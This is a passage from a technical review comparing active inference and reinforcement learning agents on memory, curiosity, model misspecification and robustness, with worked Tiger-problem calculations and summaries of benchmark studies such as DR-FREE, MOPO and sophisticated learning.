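$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},o_t)$$

The policy then acts on h_t instead of the observation alone. Training adjusts f so that h keeps the information that later rewards depend on, without anyone having to specify the possible states or their probabilities. The drawback, as *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) explains, is that the whole past has to fit into an internal state of fixed size. Transformers avoid this by rereading a window of past observations, but they cannot access anything older.

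Testing whether such a memory works requires tasks in which memory limits performance. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, found that popular tests often fail this requirement. In one common type, a simulated robot sees its joint positions but not its velocities, or the reverse. More often than not, recurrent agents that saw only one of the two beat memoryless agents that saw both, even though the recurrent agents had to infer the missing half. The recurrent network must have helped in some way other than inferring the missing half, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that an agent's memory works.

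Tao and colleagues propose checking each task by giving the agent more information and seeing whether it improves. In the game Battleship, for instance, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit, while another sees a chart of all its earlier hits and misses. An agent with a good memory could close the gap in performance between them. A third agent also sees the ships, and its performance is an upper limit that agents relying on memory usually can't reach. Their benchmark, POBAX, contains only tasks where more information produces such a gap.

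The memory may not need training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave a recurrent network random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers around it. The agents could recall observations from hundreds of steps earlier. They performed about as well as agents with fully trained memories across a wide range of tasks, including 18 from the POPGym memory benchmark, with modest losses in a few cases. In one design, freezing cut the number of trainable parameters from 1.12 million to 0.33 million.

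Even a random network can serve as memory because it mixes traces of past observations into its internal state, and the trained layers learn to read them out. How long a trace lasts depends on how much of it each step preserves. A unit that keeps half of its old value at each step retains less than 0.1% after ten steps, while one that keeps 99% retains 37% after a hundred. A large random network can contain units of both kinds.

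But Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen networks failed on counting tasks. The best policy in Tiger requires counting growls, so recalling an old observation is not enough to solve every ambiguous problem.

A good memory also doesn't make an agent look for information. In Tiger, listening gives a reward of −1 and is useless until the agent has learned what the growls mean, but it can only learn this by listening. Random exploration will probably solve this in a game with two doors, but is much less likely to succeed if the agent has to cross a building to find a clue and cross back to use it. Designers therefore sometimes add a reward for curiosity.

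### The noisy television

The simplest such reward is for surprise, meaning observations that the agent's model predicted badly. In a deterministic world, the agent explores a place until its predictions are good and then moves on. But as *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes, the same agent will keep watching a television that shows random noise, because it can't learn to predict the noise and so keeps receiving the reward.

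*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds this problem into a grid of 30 × 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same picture, while cells in the right half show a random picture at each visit. If each random pixel is equally likely to be black or white, even a perfect model's surprise is 200 × ln 2, or about 139 nats, on every visit to the right half, and zero on the left. An agent that seeks surprise should therefore end up on the right.

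An agent that seeks information gain can avoid this trap. If its model correctly treats the pixels as noise, any given picture is equally probable in every hidden state. Seeing the picture therefore doesn't change the agent's belief, and the information gain is zero.

If the agent has to learn that the pixels are noise, it will watch them for a while. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over how often a pixel is white. Its first observation of that pixel should give it 0.19 nats of information about the frequency, but after a hundred observations the next one should give only about 0.005. The surprise stays near 0.69 nats throughout. An agent that explores to gain information about its model's parameters will therefore eventually stop watching, although this may take a long time if there are many such pixels.

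This argument depends on what the model counts as a hidden state. If the current picture is part of the state, each look resolves uncertainty about it, and a new picture then replaces it. The information gain is as large as the surprise and never fades, even though the model is correct. Cooper and Velasquez's proofs exclude this case because they assume the hidden state stays the same while the agent looks.

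Agents that use learned models can end up being rewarded for noise without anyone noticing. To calculate information gain exactly, an agent must update its beliefs over all the environments it might be in. This usually takes too much computation, so agents with large neural models use substitutes. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) calculates the expected gain directly in a model small enough to store as a table, but in a learned world model it measures how far the model's internal state moves when a new observation arrives. If that state encodes random content in the observation, the measure will reward noise, much as a reward for surprise does.

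*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards the agent for improving its predictions. Noise brings no lasting improvement, so the agent gets no reward for observing it. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this reward rises and falls with information gain. A likely weakness is that the agent also gets no reward for a difficult but learnable pattern while its model makes no progress on it.

An information-seeking agent can get stuck even without noise if its model stops learning. In a second maze from the work on the fog-walls maze, the safe route to the goal leads through passages that the agent doesn't know. One version of the planner reached the goal in 298 of 300 episodes while it was learning. With learning switched off, it never reached the goal because it kept returning to the first unknown passage, which stayed as interesting as before.

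## What happens when the agent's internal model is wrong?

An agent's model can have the wrong value for a parameter, such as the accuracy of a test, or leave out something important. *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that monitors a simulated railway bridge. The agent's generative model is separate from the physical process that produces the sensor readings, and the agent can learn the model's parameters as readings arrive. This learning can correct a wrong value, but it can't help if the bridge has a type of damage that the model's possible states don't include.

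### Settling on the least-wrong explanation

Bayes' rule only compares the explanations that a model contains. If all of them are false, their probabilities still have to sum to 1, so a false explanation can end up with almost all of the probability. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, as independent observations accumulate, the probability concentrates on the explanation whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If several explanations tie, it concentrates on that group.

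Suppose the agent in the Tiger problem doesn't know how accurately it hears and considers only two values possible, 0.65 and 0.95. The true accuracy is 0.85. After each game someone shows the agent where the tiger was, so it can count the growls that came from the correct side. The divergence from the truth is 0.101 nats for 0.65 and 0.070 nats for 0.95, so the agent's belief moves towards 0.95. If 85 of the first 100 growls are correct, the odds in favour of 0.95 reach about 21 to 1. After 300 growls in the same proportion, they are about 10,000 to 1, and the agent is nearly certain of the wrong value. If the true accuracy had been 0.83, it would have become equally certain of 0.65.

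A large model with a wrong assumption can make worse predictions as it gets more data. In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen fitted curves to noisy points with a model that assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, although the noise varied. As the data accumulated, the Bayesian belief moved to ever more complicated curves that predicted worse. Bayes' rule gave these curves more weight because a mixture of them could describe the data well, even though each curve was poor on its own.

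One remedy for a wrong model is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, chosen from the data, so that each observation counts for less. In the Tiger problem, if the agent considers a growl 95% reliable, a power of 0.59 would make it count as if it were 85% reliable.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) studies what happens when several explanations fit the data equally well. In the main example, a worker with a stalled career can conclude that she has no ability, or that she has ability but her circumstances exactly cancel it. The first explanation requires an exact value only for her ability, while the second requires exact values for both her ability and her circumstances. Jin proves that the worker's belief moves towards the first explanation.

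After n observations, the odds in favour of the first explanation grow as √n, because more nearby values fit almost as well under it than under the second. The range of values that still fit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for each quantity that has to be exact. The first explanation has one such quantity and the second has two, so the weight of the first falls as 1/√n and that of the second as 1/n.

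Jin also finds that an arbitrarily small model error can change which explanation the agent adopts. Suppose the error makes the second explanation fit better by 0.001 nats per observation. After n observations, this multiplies its odds by e^(0.001n), which eventually outgrows the first explanation's √n advantage. If the constant factors are equal, the first explanation is still ahead by about 12 to 1 after 1,000 observations, but the second leads by about 220 to 1 after 10,000. Someone who saw only the first 1,000 observations would wrongly expect the agent to settle on the first explanation.

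An agent's actions influence which data it sees. The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that an agent with a wrong model may switch between actions forever, because the evidence each action produces makes another action look better.

### Overrating the growls

Suppose the Tiger agent is certain that its hearing is 90% accurate, while the true figure is still 85%. Each growl multiplies its odds by 9 instead of 17/3. With a lead of two growls, it believes the tiger is behind one door with probability 81/82 and expects to earn 8.66 by opening the other. It could wait for a lead of three and expect 9.85, but by its own model this would take another 1.30 growls on average, each with a reward of −1. Opening immediately therefore looks better by 0.11.

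The real probability of being right still depends on the true accuracy, so it is 97.0% for a lead of two and 99.5% for a lead of three. The table uses the one-shot version of the game and assumes the agent plans as far ahead as it needs to.

| Believed accuracy | Lead at which the agent opens | Its confidence then | Actual success | Actual score per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (correct) | 3 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 5.2 |
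| 0.90 | 2 | 98.8% | 97.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 99.7% | 97.0% | 4.0 |

An agent that believes its observations are 95% accurate expects to meet the tiger once in 362 games, but meets it once in 33. It acts exactly like the agent that believes they are 90% accurate, but it is more overconfident.

The agent's score falls in steps because the lead it waits for has to be a whole number. An agent that believes the figure is 0.89 still waits for a lead of three and loses nothing. At about 0.895 it switches to a lead of two, which lowers its score by 1.2 per game. A designer who tested only an error of 0.04 would conclude that the agent didn't depend on this figure.

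### Does the information bonus protect the agent?

In an appendix, Cooper and Velasquez tested agents with wrong beliefs about their sensors, each over 2,500 games. In the diagnosis task, the agent uses two tests, each 80% accurate, to identify one of four conditions. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean reward, and a dash marks a combination they didn't report.

| Task | Believed minus true accuracy | Expected free energy | Reward only |
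|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −0.15 | 99.4%, +5.11 | 99.4%, +5.20 |
| Tiger | 0 | 99.6%, +5.32 | 99.6%, +5.36 |
| Tiger | +0.05 | 96.7%, +3.66 | – |
| Tiger | +0.10 | 97.2%, +4.30 | 97.0%, +3.92 |
| Diagnosis | −0.15 | 89.1%, −2.36 | 88.6%, −2.65 |
| Diagnosis | −0.05 | 97.5%, −1.11 | – |
| Diagnosis | 0 | 97.4%, −1.36 | 89.0%, −2.40 |
| Diagnosis | +0.05 | 88.8%, −2.62 | – |
| Diagnosis | +0.10 | 89.0%, −2.52 | 87.9%, −3.04 |

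The Tiger results match the calculation above to within chance. Cooper and Velasquez suggest that epistemic value partly protects an agent that overrates its sensor, because the information bonus still rewards it for observing. But on Tiger the reward planner did just as well without the bonus. An agent that believes its sensor is 90% accurate expects to gain only 0.056 nats by listening to go from a lead of two to three, about half the 0.11 that this gain would have to outweigh.

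On Diagnosis, overrating the tests by 0.10 cut the active inference agent's success rate by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the reward planner. The active inference agent still scored slightly higher, but the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

The stopping rules from the previous section explain this pattern. With a correct model, the expected free energy agent waited for a lead of three on each test only because its information bonus outweighed a small shortfall in expected reward. If it believes the tests are 85% accurate, the shortfall grows from 0.035 to 0.33 and the bonus shrinks from 0.09 to 0.07, so it stops at a lead of two. The planner ran about 5.8 tests at every accuracy in the table, which also matches a lead of two. Its score barely fell because it had never had the advantage of waiting for a lead of three.

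On Diagnosis, an error of 0.05 removed the whole advantage and an error of 0.10 did no further harm, although Cooper and Velasquez describe the decline as graceful. They advise against the method when the error exceeds 0.15, but that threshold seems too high for this task.

Underrating the tests by 0.15 also lowered success to 89.1%. The agent stops testing early because it plans only three tests ahead, and under its model three weak tests are unlikely to change its diagnosis. Cooper and Velasquez, in contrast, say that such an agent tests more.

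A milder underestimate should help the reward planner. If it believed the tests were 75% accurate, it would value further testing 0.11 more than an immediate diagnosis. It would then wait for a lead of three and succeed about 97% of the time, without an information bonus. Nobody has reported that run, but the calculation suggests that slightly underestimating a sensor's accuracy can have the same effect as an information bonus.

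### Planning for the worst model in a set

Robust decision processes make the pessimism explicit by choosing the policy that does best in the worst environment of an uncertainty set. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to compute such a policy one step at a time when the agent can see the state:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal F(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

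For each action, the agent assumes whichever transition probabilities in the set 𝓕(s, a) lead to the worst future. It then takes the action that looks best under these assumptions.

The worst-case calculation works only if the worst case for one state and action doesn't restrict the worst case for another, a condition called rectangularity. This condition can make the policy too cautious. For example, a lorry may be carrying an unknown load. A heavy load makes braking harder, and a light one makes crosswinds more dangerous. The calculation may assume a heavy load whenever the lorry brakes and a light one whenever the wind blows, although the load is the same all day.

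In the Tiger problem, the tiger's position is hidden, so the equation doesn't apply directly, but a designer can use the same principle to choose between fixed rules, such as waiting for a lead of two or a lead of three. Suppose the designer knows only that the agent's hearing is between 80% and 90% accurate. Both rules do worst at 80%, where waiting for three earns 3.5 per game and waiting for two earns 0.6, so the robust choice is three. If the accuracy turns out to be 90%, waiting for three earns only 0.11 less per game than waiting for two.

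Guarding against a wider range of possible accuracies reduces the agent's reward more. If the accuracy might be as low as 65%, the robust rule is to wait for a lead of four, which gives up about 1.0 per game if the true accuracy is 85%. At 65% the agent would still lose 9.8 per game, so it should decline to play if it is allowed to.

### A worst-case version of free energy

Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, bring this idea into the free energy framework. Their method, DR-FREE, starts from a trained model p̄, which gives the probability of the next state x after each action u. The true environment p is unknown, but the method assumes that it lies within a certain divergence of the trained model:

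$$D_{KL}\big[p(x_k\mid x_{k-1},u_k)\,\|\,\bar p(x_k\mid x_{k-1},u_k)\big]\le\eta(x_{k-1},u_k)$$

The radius η can differ between states and actions, so a designer can express more doubt about some parts of the model than others. The policy then minimises the largest free energy in this uncertainty set:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{p}\ D_{KL}\big[p_{0:N}\,\|\,q_{0:N}\big]+\mathbb E_p\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N}c(x_k)+c(u_k)\Big]$$

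Here p₀:N is the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions, c is the cost of being in a state or taking an action, and q describes the behaviour the designer wants. Shafiei and colleagues call q the generative model, but in some of their experiments it encodes only the destination, so "target" is a clearer name here.

The maximisation ranges over infinitely many possible environments, but they prove that the agent can find its value by minimising a convex function of a single number. The result for each state and action is a "cost of ambiguity", η + c̃. To see why η appears, one can split the divergence from the target into two parts:

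$$D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=D_{KL}[p\,\|\,\bar p]+\mathbb E_p\big[\ln(\bar p/q)\big]$$

The first part can't exceed η because of the constraint. The term c̃ covers the worst that the environment can do to the rest of the free energy, including costs at later steps. The best policy is then a softmax, a rule that makes an action exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

$$\pi(u_k\mid x_{k-1})\propto q(u_k\mid x_{k-1})\,\exp\big[-c(u_k)-\eta(x_{k-1},u_k)-\tilde c(x_{k-1},u_k)\big]$$

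If two actions differ only in their radius, which is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, the agent picks the first about 7.4 times as often. The agent therefore avoids actions whose effects its model may predict badly. Shafiei and colleagues also prove that model uncertainty never lowers the free energy an agent can achieve.

### The rover and the Ant

The main test used small wheeled rovers in a 3 by 2 metre arena, mostly in simulation. Each had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Before training the model, Shafiei and colleagues corrupted the recorded positions by adding a tenth of the rover's current coordinates. A rover one metre from the centre of the arena would appear to move about 10 cm further out, roughly its own width.

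With DR-FREE, the rover reached the goal from every starting point tested. A free energy agent that ignored model error crashed unless the straight path to the goal was clear, and letting it plan further ahead didn't help. Its attraction to the goal outweighed its penalty for nearby obstacles, so it always took the shortest path. When the researchers replaced the biased model with a correct one, DR-FREE completed the task even with an ambiguity radius of zero, which makes no allowance for model error. This supports their view that model error caused the crashes. DR-FREE also guided a real rover to its goal, taking about 0.22 seconds per decision.

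Shafiei and colleagues set the radius with a formula, not by estimating the model's error. The formula gives smaller values near the goal, to represent greater confidence there, but the bias they had added grew with distance from the centre of the arena, wherever the goal was.

The choice of radius affects the agent's behaviour. When Shafiei and colleagues enlarged the radius by 50%, a rover near the middle obstacle drove into it. The term for η dominated the policy, and η was lowest towards the goal, on the other side of the obstacle, so the rover avoided uncertainty about its model even though the model could predict the collision. Raising the radius as a precaution can therefore make the agent more dangerous. The method offers no way to estimate the right value from data, which Shafiei and colleagues identify as future work.

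They also tested DR-FREE on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over or jumping too high. All the agents used a neural network model learned from 10,000 observations of random behaviour. An episode ended early if the robot became "unhealthy", for example because its body was too close to the ground. They ran each method 30 times.

| Method | Runs in which the Ant became unhealthy |
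|---|---|
| DR-FREE | 0% |
| The same method with a radius of zero | 6% |
| MaxDiff, a reinforcement learning method that favours varied paths | 20% |
| NN-MPPI, which simulates many action sequences and averages the best | 23% |

DR-FREE also had the highest average return. But a 6% failure rate over 30 runs is only about two failures, and the difference between that and none could easily be chance. Even a method that never failed in 30 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The larger gap, between the version with zero radius and the two other methods, can't come from protection against model error, since a radius of zero provides none.

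In *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, Shafiei, Graciani Rodrigues and Russo (2026) study a controller that knows how the environment responds to its actions but is unsure of the target, the model that describes the desired behaviour. The inner problem, maximising over the target, is much harder than when the environment is uncertain because it is no longer equivalent to a convex problem. Their algorithm improves its answer by repeatedly solving a linear approximation.

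The convergence argument shows that the algorithm approaches a point where no small change helps at first order. In a non-convex problem, that point may not be the worst case, so the agent could prepare for a milder error than the set allows. The only experiment used a simulated pendulum, which the controller kept upright over 100 runs. The paper reports no comparison with an ordinary controller, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not that the robustness was necessary.

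### Planners that exploit their own models

A wrong model can give an agent misplaced confidence, and in model-based reinforcement learning, planning can make the problem worse. A planner compares many possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted return. Some plans rank highly only because the model overestimates their return, so the planner can end up favoring plans for which the model is wrong.

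Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0, and the model's prediction for each has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. The plan it picks will have a predicted value of about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans this rises to about 3.9, so a more thorough search makes the planner overestimate its chosen plan by more.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived. In the least random version of the model, the agent discovered movements that stopped the simulated monsters from completing a shot. It scored 2,086 in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 of an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, the trick stopped working reliably. The agent's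 score fell to 918 in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

Small errors also accumulate. If a model has a 2% chance of a serious mistake at each step, a simulated path of 50 steps has only a 36% chance of containing none, compared with 90% for a path of five steps. Michael Janner and colleagues therefore proposed in 2019 that agents run many short simulations, starting from states they had actually visited. TD-MPC2, a 2024 method for controlling simulated robots, plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the value of the state it reaches. That estimate can also be wrong, but its errors don't grow over dozens of simulated steps.

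The rover experiments provide more recent evidence of the same trade-off. Shafiei and colleagues gave MaxDiff the biased model and varied its planning horizon, testing each setting from 12 starting points. MaxDiff reached the goal in 25% to 40% of runs with the shortest horizons and in every run at some intermediate settings. It did worse again with longer horizons, which they suggest may be because it was planning with a wrong model. Their direct comparison with DR-FREE used a horizon of two, where MaxDiff performed worst, so it shows only that DR-FREE needed less tuning on this task.

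Another remedy is to penalise plans that rely on uncertain predictions. Tianhe Yu and colleagues did this in 2020 for agents that learn only from recorded data. Their method, MOPO, trains several models, each of which predicts what will happen next and a standard deviation for that prediction. It then subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u is the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The agent should then be less likely to choose plans that exploit an error, provided that u is large where the error is. A designer could instead measure how much the models disagree, which can be a good warning where data are scarce, because the models' predictions are poorly constrained there and may differ. Neither measure gives a warning if all the data share the same fault. Several models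 trained on the rover's corrupted positions would have learned the same bias, and nothing in the data would have increased their predicted uncertainty about it.

If the agent can keep collecting real experience, its exploitation of model errors partly corrects itself. The agent tries a plan whose predicted result was too good, observes the worse result and adds it to the training data. This is acceptable in a video game, but not if the first attempt can wreck a robot. Engineers can instead vary the simulator during training so that the policy can't depend on the quirks of one version.

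MOPO and active inference treat model uncertainty in opposite ways. The novelty term in expected free energy rewards an agent for visiting places where it has much to learn, while MOPO's penalty keeps it away from them, as a larger radius does in DR-FREE. Both can suit the same robot at different times. A rover on an empty test floor can usefully explore how it skids, but in a narrow gap between two obstacles it should stick to movements it can already predict.

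## Is active inference more robust than reinforcement learning?

Direct comparisons don't yet show that active inference is more robust overall than reinforcement learning, though its supporters expect it to be. Active inference agents did better in several comparisons, but apparently because they had a more suitable model or a better way of learning from their observations. An active inference agent with a wrong model can fail as badly as a reinforcement learning agent with the same model.

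### The engineering case

In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) argues that conventional robots are brittle partly because engineers build them from separate modules for perception, planning and control, each with its own objective. An active inference robot would do all three by minimising free energy under one generative model. It would also represent its own uncertainty, so it could choose an action to resolve it. For example, a football robot that can't see the ball would move to get a better view before trying to kick.

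For the computational half of the argument, De Vries proposes splitting the model into a network of small parts, each of which updates its belief when a neighbouring part sends it something new. If a camera fails, the parts connected to it lose information and their beliefs drift back towards the prior, while the rest of the network keeps working. If the robot must act before the calculation has finished, it uses the beliefs it has reached so far. Performance should therefore fall gradually when sensors fail or when time or battery power runs short.

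De Vries presents no benchmark comparisons and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated". The argument also supports keeping a belief more than choosing actions by expected free energy. A Kalman filter keeps predicting when a reading is missing, and a reinforcement learning policy could act on beliefs computed by the same kind of network. De Vries accepts that Bayesian reinforcement learning and POMDP methods can represent uncertainty, but objects that designers have to add a separate component to do so. That may make the system harder to build, but it doesn't make the finished policy less robust.

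De Vries also points out that it is hard to specify a reward function for every condition a robot will meet. An active inference agent can instead learn its preferences from experience, but an experiment by Sajid and colleagues suggests that this can go badly wrong. They let agents in a small grid world learn to prefer whatever they often observed. Some agents kept falling into a hole, came to prefer it, and after five trials went straight there. Sajid and colleagues would not call this a failure, because they count an agent as successful if it keeps up a consistent pattern of behaviour, but an engineer who wanted the agent to reach the goal would.

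### When the two choose the same actions

An active inference agent and a reinforcement learning agent are equally robust if they always choose the same actions. In the simplest case, described by Sajid and colleagues, the designer treats rewards as log preferences and removes epistemic value, which makes minimising expected free energy the same as maximising expected reward. Cooper and Velasquez's equivalence keeps epistemic value, but as a bonus that a reward planner could also use.

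Active inference and reinforcement learning agents can also perform differently because of how they plan. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues that standard active inference does not match an optimal reward maximiser when it plans more than one step ahead. Standard active inference scores fixed sequences of actions. At the start of the Tiger problem, "listen, then open the left door" has an expected reward of −46. "Listen, then open the door that didn't growl" has an expected reward of −7.5, but it isn't a fixed sequence, because the second action depends on what the agent hears. Sophisticated inference, a newer version, searches a tree of possible actions and observations, so it can find such plans unless it prunes the branch that contains them.

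Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, derive the active inference objective afresh from variational and causal inference. They assume that the agent's belief uses the same encoder and transition model as its model of the world. The agent then maximises

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[\ln P(x'\mid s')]}_{\text{model learning}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[\ln P_R(x'')]}_{\text{preferred outcomes}}+\underbrace{H[\pi]}_{\text{randomness of actions}}$$

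Here x′ is the next observation, s′ is the agent's internal prediction of the next state, x″ is the observation that follows its next action, and P_R describes the observations the designer wants. The first term is ordinary model learning. The other two amount to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for reaching good outcomes. Someone who considers epistemic value essential could reject this derivation because the final objective has no separate term for information gain.

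### A frozen lake with a moving goal

Sajid and colleagues compared active inference and reinforcement learning on a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem. The agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid to reach a Frisbee, which is on one of two squares, while the other square is a hole. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has made 15 moves. The agent scores 100 for reaching the Frisbee and 0 otherwise. In the changing version, the Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times in 500 episodes without warning.

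Two of the rival agents used Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action in each state, and differed in how often they tried random actions. The third was a Bayesian reinforcement learner that estimated the effects of its moves and the location of the reward, sampled 50 possible models from its beliefs, and averaged their action values. The table gives average scores over 200 runs.

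| Agent | Fixed lake | Changing lake |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random actions fading out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

In the fixed lake, the Bayesian learner and the active inference agent performed almost equally well. They also behaved alike when Sajid and colleagues varied the rewards. With no reward at all, both kept exploring and reached the Frisbee in 40% and 44% of episodes, while Q-learning moved in circles. With a penalty for the hole but no reward for the Frisbee, both avoided the two squares until time ran out.

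The large gap in the changing lake comes from the agents' models. Sajid and colleagues gave the active inference agent a hidden state with two values, one for each arrangement of the Frisbee and the hole, so when the agent fell into the hole, it inferred that the arrangement had switched. The Bayesian learner had no such state, so it treated each episode as more evidence about one fixed location. Suppose such a learner starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for a square, then finds the Frisbee there 100 times. Its estimate for that square would fall to one half only after 100 failures. The real learner likewise took longer to recover after each swap.

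A reward maximiser with the two-state model should match the active inference agent's score of 98.9. It would guess wrongly in the first episode half the time and fall into the hole once after each swap, losing 5.5 of 500 episodes on average. Curiosity can't improve on this because nothing in the lake reveals the arrangement in advance. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with more design choices might perform similarly.

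The swaps also stayed within the possibilities that the designers had put into the active inference agent's model. If the Frisbee had moved to a third square, the agent would have had no hidden state for that arrangement. Q-learning could have found the new location by trial and error, although slowly.

### Foraging through hidden seasons

Hodson and colleagues compared active inference with a stronger baseline, a Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning agent. This agent treats its uncertainty about the model as part of the state, so it can plan for what it will learn. But it values learning only for the reward it expects to gain within its planning horizon.

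The agents lived on a 10 × 10 grid and had to find food, water and a place to sleep. The location of each resource depended on the season, which the agents could see only from a hill in the centre. At each step, the season had a 5% chance of changing to the next. An agent died after 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep, and a trial lasted at most 100 steps. The agents knew how the seasons changed but had to learn where the resources were in each season, and they kept this knowledge between trials.

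All searched nine steps ahead with the same kind of tree search. Sophisticated inference also assigned value to information about the current season. Sophisticated learning, the new method, simulated what it would learn from each possible sequence of actions and reinterpreted earlier observations using later ones. For example, an agent that finds food without knowing the season can walk to the hill. If the walk takes three steps and the hill shows that it is winter, there is about an 86% chance that the season has not changed since the agent found the food, so it can record that location as a winter one.

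The table gives the estimated mean survival in steps, from up to 2,000 runs per agent.

| Agent | Trial 20 | Trial 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | 27.42 | 40.78 |
| Sophisticated inference | 24.80 | 37.68 |
| Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning | 26.18 | 30.31 |
| The same, with a bonus for rarely visited squares | 24.85 | 27.61 |

Hodson and colleagues report that the sophisticated learning agent survived 35% longer than the Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning agent in early trials. That figure matches the results at trial 40. At trial 20, sophisticated learning led by about 5%, and sophisticated inference was still behind the Bayes-adaptive agent.

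While it was still learning, the Bayes-adaptive agent rarely calculated that climbing the hill was worthwhile, because knowing the season doesn't help an agent that doesn't know where the food is in that season. The knowledge becomes useful later, probably often beyond the nine steps the agent could plan ahead. An information bonus can make up for a short planning horizon, as in the diagnosis task, but a bonus for rarely visited squares sent the agent to empty parts of the grid and lowered its survival.

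When the agents knew all the resource locations from the start, ordinary Bayesian reinforcement learning did better than sophisticated inference. Hodson and colleagues think that sophisticated inference probably visited the hill too often.

It is unclear how much of sophisticated learning's advantage comes from active inference. Sophisticated learning differed from the Bayes-adaptive agent in valuing information and in reinterpreting earlier observations. A reward maximiser can also reinterpret observations, because this depends on how the agent makes inferences, not on its objective. But sophisticated inference outperformed the Bayes-adaptive agent by trial 40 without simulating this reinterpretation, so valuing information probably accounts for a good part of the advantage.

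Sophisticated learning could also fail to recover from an early mistake. If it assigned a resource to the wrong season, it could keep returning to the wrong place and never gather the evidence to correct itself. Looking back over earlier observations did not always fix the mistake. Hodson and colleagues note that any Bayesian agent can get stuck this way.

They also tried 15 other arrangements of the resources, but their reported results compare only the two active inference agents. The sophisticated learning agent survived slightly longer at trial 40 (26.2 steps against 25.0), and the two were level by trial 110. The agents learned each arrangement from scratch, so the results show that the faster learning wasn't specific to one map, but not how an agent copes when a map it has already learned changes.

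### Beyond small grids

The computation needed to plan by tree search grows quickly with the number of steps. With five possible moves, there are nearly two million sequences of nine actions. In Hodson and colleagues' program, a search four steps deep took 160,421 function calls, or 257 if the program stored and reused earlier results. The stored values were sometimes inaccurate, and agents planning five or more steps ahead survived longer without them. A Bayes-adaptive reward maximiser has the same problem with computation. Deep reinforcement learning largely avoids it by training a network to choose actions directly, but that network may no longer contain an explicit belief.

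*AXIOM* (2025) describes a Bayesian agent that learns simple video games from raw pixels without neural networks. It models a game as a collection of objects and expands its model when the existing parts don't explain what it sees. Within 10,000 steps of play, it learned more efficiently than both model-based and model-free deep reinforcement learning agents, with about a tenth as many parameters as standard models.

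Fast learning can help an agent recover from a change, but the agent may still fail to recognise what has stayed the same. Changing the colour or shape of objects partway through training tests this recognition more directly. An agent that identifies objects partly by colour might treat a red ball that turns blue as a new kind of object and have to relearn how it moves. If it links the blue ball to the red one, it can use what it already knows. The outcome depends on how the model defines an object, which is separate from whether the agent maximises reward or minimises expected free energy.

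Akgül and colleagues take a different approach to larger tasks. They observe that active inference has not yet brought major practical gains over the best reinforcement learning, and they add ideas from active inference to an existing method that predicts the whole distribution of returns. They compared the resulting agent with others on 19 simulated control tasks and measured how quickly each agent learned and its final return. On seven tasks with soft robots, their agent's average rank for learning speed was 1.5, compared with 2.0 for a version without the active inference component. Neither measure shows how the agents respond to a false observation or a changed environment.

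Their agent also doesn't learn to predict how the environment changes from one state to the next. Training it therefore takes less computation, but it lacks the kind of prediction that let the robot arm detect its frozen encoder. So a method can use the mathematics of active inference without the feature that seemed most useful against faulty sensors.

### What a fair comparison would need

These studies don't establish whether the objective, the model or some other design choice produced the better result. A hand-specified model gives one agent knowledge that the other must learn. Small discrete tasks let an agent consider every possibility, which few real robots can do. Extra computation or more careful tuning can favor one agent, and comparison with a simple baseline can make an ordinary improvement look like an advantage of the framework.

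| Study | Where the model came from | Tasks | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajid and colleagues | Supplied by hand, including both arrangements | 3 × 3 grid | The rivals had no hidden state for the arrangement |
| Hodson and colleagues | Season changes supplied, resource locations learned | 10 × 10 grid | They chose the task to suit the new method, which also did extra inference |
| *AXIOM* | Learned from pixels, with built-in assumptions about objects | Simple games | The assumptions about objects may explain the faster learning |
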